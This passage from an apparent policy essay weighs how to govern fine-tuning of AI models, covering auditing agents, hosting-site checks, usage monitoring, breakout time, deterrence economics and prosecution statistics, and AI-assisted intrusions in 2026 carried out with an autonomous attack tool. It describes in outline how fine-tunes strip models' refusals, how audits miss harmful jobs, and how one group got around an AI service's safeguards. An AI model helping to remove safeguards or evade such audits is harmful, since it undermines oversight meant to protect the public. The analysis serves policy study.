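*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the training data and questions the model before and after fine-tuning. In a deliberately difficult test, the agent caught 56.2 percent of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a service runs 80,000 jobs and 80 of them are harmful, the same share assumed for the Llama versions on Hugging Face. The agent would catch 45 of the harmful jobs and flag about 800 harmless ones, so about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the 1 percent is a single false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models.

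This might be acceptable for a private company. It could hold back the 845 flagged models until an employee had checked them, which is a manageable workload. Customers would have to accept that strangers might read their training data, including medical notes or unpublished research. Safety researchers would face more delays than most, since they sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to study it. People with something to hide could avoid the check by fine-tuning open-weight models instead.

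### Uploads to hosting sites

A site such as Hugging Face can examine a fine-tuned model once somebody uploads it, however little compute the training took. For a basic check, the example model could write 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so this would take 2 x 10^17 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the compute used for the fine-tune. Testing 80,000 models of that size would take 1.6 x 10^22 FLOP, or about $11,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. The actual cost might be several times that, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

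The results would be harder to use, since a model that solves many intrusion problems may belong to a penetration tester. The site could ask uploaders who they are and what a high-scoring model is for, though this would somewhat burden researchers who publish anonymously for good reasons. Uploads are already public, so testing them intrudes on privacy much less than reading electricity records or private training data.

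However, the maker may use the model before uploading it, and a maker who never shares it avoids the check altogether. Hosting sites are therefore most useful for stopping one person's fine-tune from reaching thousands of others.

### Watching how people use models

If governments can't detect the fine-tuning, they could monitor how people use the finished model. Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would avoid this for as long as possible. The rules in *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing models because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

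Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop others that can, and also models that someone could modify to do either. A base model that is harmless as released is therefore already catastrophically dangerous by this definition if an hour of fine-tuning would turn it into a competent guide to making a pandemic virus.

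Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor its use. They could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so governments would have to monitor small clusters too and end the treaty's exemption for 16 chips. Monitoring individual queries would in effect mean reading what people ask on their own machines, and Ansari notes that it affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs.

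Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult, and that not training the model would be far easier. Deleting the model afterwards is unreliable because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The case for leaving current use alone depends on today's open models staying below the line even after the best available fine-tune. Developers haven't reported testing this for the stronger models released since gpt-oss.

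### Breakout time

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to get a weapon after deciding to cheat. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that others could notice and respond. For AI, Scher and colleagues define breakout time as how long a group would take to build a superintelligence once it started.

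This is an argument for a low cap, because the closer permitted models are to the dangerous level, the less compute a violator needs to reach it. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and a violator has 10,000 hidden H100s, roughly the size at which detection starts to fail. Continuing from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take 116 days at peak speed. Starting from 10^25 would take 105 days, and starting from 9 x 10^25 would take 12. Raising the cap tenfold from 10^24 therefore shortens the violator's training run by only 11 days, so on compute alone the argument is weak unless the cap is already near the dangerous level. The argument is stronger if permitted models can speed up AI research, because a higher cap then gives the violator a more capable research assistant as well as a better starting point.

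The time available can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development but keep adding chips. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but two years later it would need less than 6. A shorter warning requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months. The numbers depend on assumptions about what each country gains, but they show why the draft treaty would let its governing council limit chip production.

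For a small fine-tune, breakout time is about an hour once the data are ready. Preparing the data may take weeks, but it can look like ordinary study or programming. No inspectorate can respond within an hour, so base models must be weak enough that even a very good fine-tune leaves them below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level for some subject is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP and a fine-tune can add a compute-equivalent gain of 20, the cap on base models has to be 5 x 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI used about that much compute to train gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download.

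## Whether penalties after the fact deter and catch offenders

If inspectors miss nearly every one-hour fine-tuning job, a government can still threaten to punish whoever misuses the resulting model. The threat deters only people who think the police may catch them and who care about being punished. Economists have studied such threats since the 1960s, and police statistics give some idea of how often computer criminals get caught.

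### The expected penalty

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a theory of crime doesn't need special assumptions about criminals' psychology or inherited traits. People considering a crime weigh what they might gain against what they might lose, as they would with any other choice. In Becker's model, the prospects of someone who commits a crime are

expected utility = p x U(Y - f) + (1 - p) x U(Y)

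where Y is the person's income including the proceeds of the crime, f is the penalty in money terms, p is the probability of punishment, and U is how much the person values a given sum. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the crime is worth committing if the proceeds exceed p x f, the expected penalty.

Suppose someone who fine-tunes a model for a crime has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected penalty is $10,000, whether the crime does $20,000 of damage or $20 billion. To make the expected penalty equal the harm, a court would have to set the fine at 100 times the harm, which is $2 million in the first case and $2 trillion in the second.

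Under the formula, a government could save money on detectives by halving p and doubling f without losing deterrence, but only if offenders can pay the larger fine. For someone with $50,000, a fine of $1 million and a fine of $1 billion both have an expected cost of $500 at a 1 percent chance of conviction. Prison can deter people who have no money, but sentences have limits too. Britain's offence of making hacking tools carries at most two years, so a 1 percent chance of conviction means an expected sentence of about a week at most.

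Becker also discussed a common opinion among people with experience of the courts, that a higher chance of conviction reduces crime more than a longer sentence does. In his model, this would mean that offenders enjoy risk. Another possible explanation is that people hardly think about a punishment they don't expect to receive. In either case, a government that wants to deter small fine-tunes should focus more on the chance of conviction (p) than on the size of the penalty (f).

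### Shavell's four conditions

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared penalties after an accident with regulation in advance, a choice Becker's formula doesn't cover. He identified four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The same factors apply to deliberate misuse, where penalties can include prison as well as damages.

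Liability has an advantage when the person taking the risk understands it better than officials do. A fine-tuner knows what the training data are for, while officials usually don't know the fine-tuning is happening. But a fine-tuner can remove a safeguard without knowing it, as in the experiment with plot summaries. With biological weapons, government scientists may know from secret research which abilities are dangerous, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a hobbyist careful about a risk they have never heard of.

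A major weakness of liability is that many offenders could not pay for the harm they cause. Anyone with $42 can do the example fine-tune, but few such people could compensate even one hospital for a week without its files. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, which works for drivers because police can check number plates, but nobody can check whether a person training a model at home is insured.

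A fine-tuner also has a good chance of avoiding a lawsuit. The victim of an intrusion may never learn that the attacker used a model, let alone who modified it, and an adapter file doesn't have to include its maker's name.

Liability costs less to administer than a permit system because courts become involved only when something goes wrong, whereas a permit system has to deal with everyone who modifies a model.

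Two of the four conditions seem to favor regulating small fine-tuners in advance. But advance regulation helps only if the regulator can reach people whom the courts can't, and a regulator is unlikely to notice a fine-tuning run that takes an hour. The answer is clearer for the company that made the base model.

| Condition | Small fine-tuner | Developer of a large base model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Knows the purpose, may miss side effects | Knows the model well; officials may know more about weapons |
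| Ability to pay | Small harms only | Large harms, but not a catastrophe |
| Chance of escaping suit | High | Low, unless the company is abroad |
| Cost of regulating in advance | High, with tens of thousands of people to check | Low, with perhaps a few dozen companies |

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, published the same year, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak when people can't pay or may never face a suit. For AI, that suggests rules in advance for the few companies that make large base models, with penalties for the many people who modify them. The finding doesn't show how much the penalties would contribute, which depends on how many offenders the police catch.

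### How often police catch computer criminals

The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated from a survey that England and Wales had about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse in the year to March 2025. In the five years to March 2025, 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing, according to an answer from ministers on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records. That is about 198 a year, or one for every 3,500 incidents. If each incident carried that risk of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be about $290.

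This comparison is crude. Many of the incidents were minor, and prosecutors can charge a hacker with fraud or blackmail instead. The survey covers people, not companies, so it leaves out many of the most serious attacks. Most importantly, one offender can cause thousands of incidents, which makes the risk per offender much higher than the risk per incident. If each incident carried an independent 1 in 3,500 chance of a hearing, someone who caused 1,000 of them would have about a 25 percent chance of going to court.

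The prosecution rate is higher when only police-recorded cases are counted. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* reported 57 prosecutions from 17,600 recorded cases, or 0.3 percent. The law firm that compiled the figures blamed the low rate on a lack of police resources. By comparison, the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* reported that 12 percent of firearm offences led to a charge or summons.

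Prosecutors usually win the cases they bring. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) found that nearly 90 percent of hacking prosecutions in the previous year ended in conviction, although the chance of prison was only 16 percent. The main difficulty is identifying an offender within reach of the courts, so new offences and longer sentences alone would do little.

More recent official rates are harder to track. The Home Office's yearly bulletin usually has a chapter on fraud and computer misuse, but the outline of *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* doesn't list one. Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports a law firm's finding that fraud and computer-misuse offences rose by 88 percent in five years while the staff assigned to them grew by 31 percent. Each full-time employee now has about 448 offences a year, up from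 311.

### Shutting down sellers of attacks

Clearance rates show how many offenders police catch, but not how many people police deter. The best evidence on deterrence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. For a few dollars a month, customers can flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Many customers are teenagers trying to knock opponents out of online games. Researchers can count these attacks from outside, which they can't do for most crimes. Booters also resemble sellers of fine-tuned intrusion models, since both offer unskilled customers something they couldn't make themselves.

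*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. It found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases, which weakens the case for deterring people by making an example of a few. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI-led operation in December 2018, which included arrests and the seizure of 15 domains, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the same operation using traffic records from internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction.

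Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized another 13 in May 2023. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and hosted the warning page that the seized addresses led to, so they could see who kept coming back. They also collected attack counts from several independent sources, including decoy servers that attackers mistake for vulnerable machines. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect given the season and the existing trend, and then to test whether the seizures had reduced attacks.

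| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a security company (the type booters mostly sell) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million |

Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent overall and found that the drop lasted about six weeks at most. This may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The second round of seizures had no clear effect. Just over half of the booters seized in the first round came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second round did. The two largest services by their own counts, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

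The operation did have some lasting effects. The reopened sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the originals, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. People on a large hacking forum were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the police as unskilled. In Becker's terms, this matters because people act on the risk they believe they face.

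Search advertisements were the cheapest measure and may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising (Vu et al.). The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

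A government could run similar advertisements for people searching for nudification models, many of whom may not know that using one is illegal. Takedowns would probably achieve less against sellers of models than they did against booters. A booter's customers lose the service when police seize its servers, but people who have already bought a model still have the file.

### Criminal cases involving AI

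Police and companies have caught some people who misused AI, mostly because those people dealt with strangers. In November 2024, Danish police arrested the man they believed ran a platform for AI-generated images of child abuse. Its users made a token payment online for a password, so they had to leave some trace. Police from 19 countries pursued them in Operation Cumberland, and when Europol announced the operation in February 2025, police had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25.

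In October 2024 a judge in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison. He had used software with an AI feature to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold in internet chatrooms. Police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer. The sentence was so long partly because he had also encouraged other men to rape children, so it doesn't show what someone would get for the images alone.

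In a complaint made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that members of a group had collected customers' leaked passwords and keys to its AI image service, found ways around the safeguards, and sold the resulting access to people who made fake sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Some members then began blaming one another, and in February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An American civil court can do little to someone in Iran who has no property in the United States.

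The Microsoft case involved stolen access to a closed model, not fine-tuning. The model ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could see the stolen keys in use and cancel them. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals, nobody would have had records of how they used it. We also can't learn from these cases how many offenders go undetected.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

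A sudden rise in AI-assisted intrusions has since tested how well existing law deters attackers. Japan requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator counted fewer than 200 cases of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 cases in September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to the first half of October.

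Investigators think AI played a part in many of the cases, but the regulator hasn't published a separate count of those. The figures may count one attack more than once, because several customers of a breached cloud provider may each report a leak. But they also exclude banks and telephone companies, so the real total is probably higher.

Officials elsewhere describe the same trend without giving totals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI dates the current campaigns to at least October and warns that they have targeted governments and police forces as well as companies.

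Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that was published in July. The user sets a goal, and a language model divides it into steps, runs the tools and uses the results to choose what to try next. Attackers adopted it within weeks. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an earlier alert, says that ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once. The victims include about 67,000 people whose details attackers took from South Korean financial institutions.

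ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, but withdrawing the original didn't stop people from copying it, just as it hadn't with LLaMA's weights.

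Breaking into computers was already a crime in Britain, Japan and the United States, and that didn't stop attacks from rising. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's December warning came with no arrests or charges. Still, there might have been many more attacks without the threat of punishment, and investigations of computer crime often take longer than two months. But some of the attackers have little reason to fear a foreign court. Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for one ARTEX campaign, in which the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts.

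The attacks provide less evidence about fine-tuning. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combined these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. The agency added that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. They mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Many attackers therefore seem not to have needed fine-tuning, so even a perfectly enforced limit on modifications would have missed them. An earlier cap on base models might have left them with weaker models, but it wouldn't have removed the programs that direct those models.

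### Harm that happens only once

Society can learn from the intrusions of 2026 because there are so many of them. Police can study the attackers' methods, companies can fix the weaknesses they exploited, and courts can imprison repeat offenders. A gang that attacks every week also gives investigators a new chance to catch it each week. Most of the damage, however painful, can be recovered from.

Penalties for this kind of harm don't have to work very well to be worth having. If they prevent a third of attacks, as the 2018 operation did for ten weeks, they reduce the number of victims by a third.

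The position is different if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose that without any penalties ten people a year would try to cause a pandemic with the help of a fine-tuned model, and that each would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty. Over ten years there would be 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success would be

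1 - 0.95^100 = 0.994

or more than 99 percent. Now suppose that penalties deter nine out of ten of these people, which would be an astonishing achievement for any criminal law. That leaves ten attempts in the decade:

1 - 0.95^10 = 0.40

The chance of a pandemic is still 40 percent. Penalties would have to deter about 998 of every 1,000 people to reduce it to 1 percent. A cap on base models could also bring the risk after deterrence down to about 1 percent if it reduced each attempt's chance of success from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

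The police would search much harder for someone who had caused a pandemic than for someone who had stolen passwords, so they would be more likely to catch them. But a person willing to kill thousands of people may not expect to survive or may not care about prison. The law also cannot punish a million deaths much more severely than a hundred. Even a huge investigation can take years. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI spent almost seven years on the case. Its main suspect, a government scientist, killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

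Legislators can make preparation a crime, as Britain's terrorism law does, so that offenders can be punished before they carry out an attack. An undercover officer posing as a seller of dangerous models might find a plotter before anyone is hurt, much as the officer in the chatroom found the man from Bolton. Intervening this early is the most useful thing criminal law can do about irreversible harm. But it works best on people who look for help, which plotters need less when fine-tuning is easy.

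### Making attacks less rewarding

Governments can also reduce what an attacker stands to gain. If an attack succeeds with probability s and brings in G dollars, a calculating criminal will attempt it when

s x G > p x f

In another hypothetical case, a gang would make $200,000 from a successful attack and has a 30 percent chance of success. Its expected gain is $60,000, compared with the expected penalty of $10,000 in the earlier example. Police would have to raise the chance of punishment from 1 percent to more than 6 percent to make the attack unprofitable on average. If the victim's defences instead cut the chance of success to 3 percent, the expected gain would fall to $6,000, less than the existing expected penalty. Good defences also work against foreign governments and others whom courts cannot punish.

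Cyber defences seem to have plenty of room for improvement. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent attacks, and that today's AI tools make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. AI can help with the repairs. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. British agencies are also planning Cyber Shield, a national defence system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses (ICAEW, *Cyber roundup*).

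This is a good answer to people who think that every dangerous fine-tune has to be stopped at the source, but it is incomplete even for attacks on computers. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Future attack programs may also be harder to detect. Attackers can download a new model in an evening, while a hospital may need years to replace equipment that nobody can update.

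Defence against disease is even slower. In addition to DNA screening, governments can stockpile masks and monitor sewage for new viruses, but nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight the way a software company can send a repair to millions of computers. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. No vaccine for a new disease had ever been developed so quickly, but more than a million people had already died.
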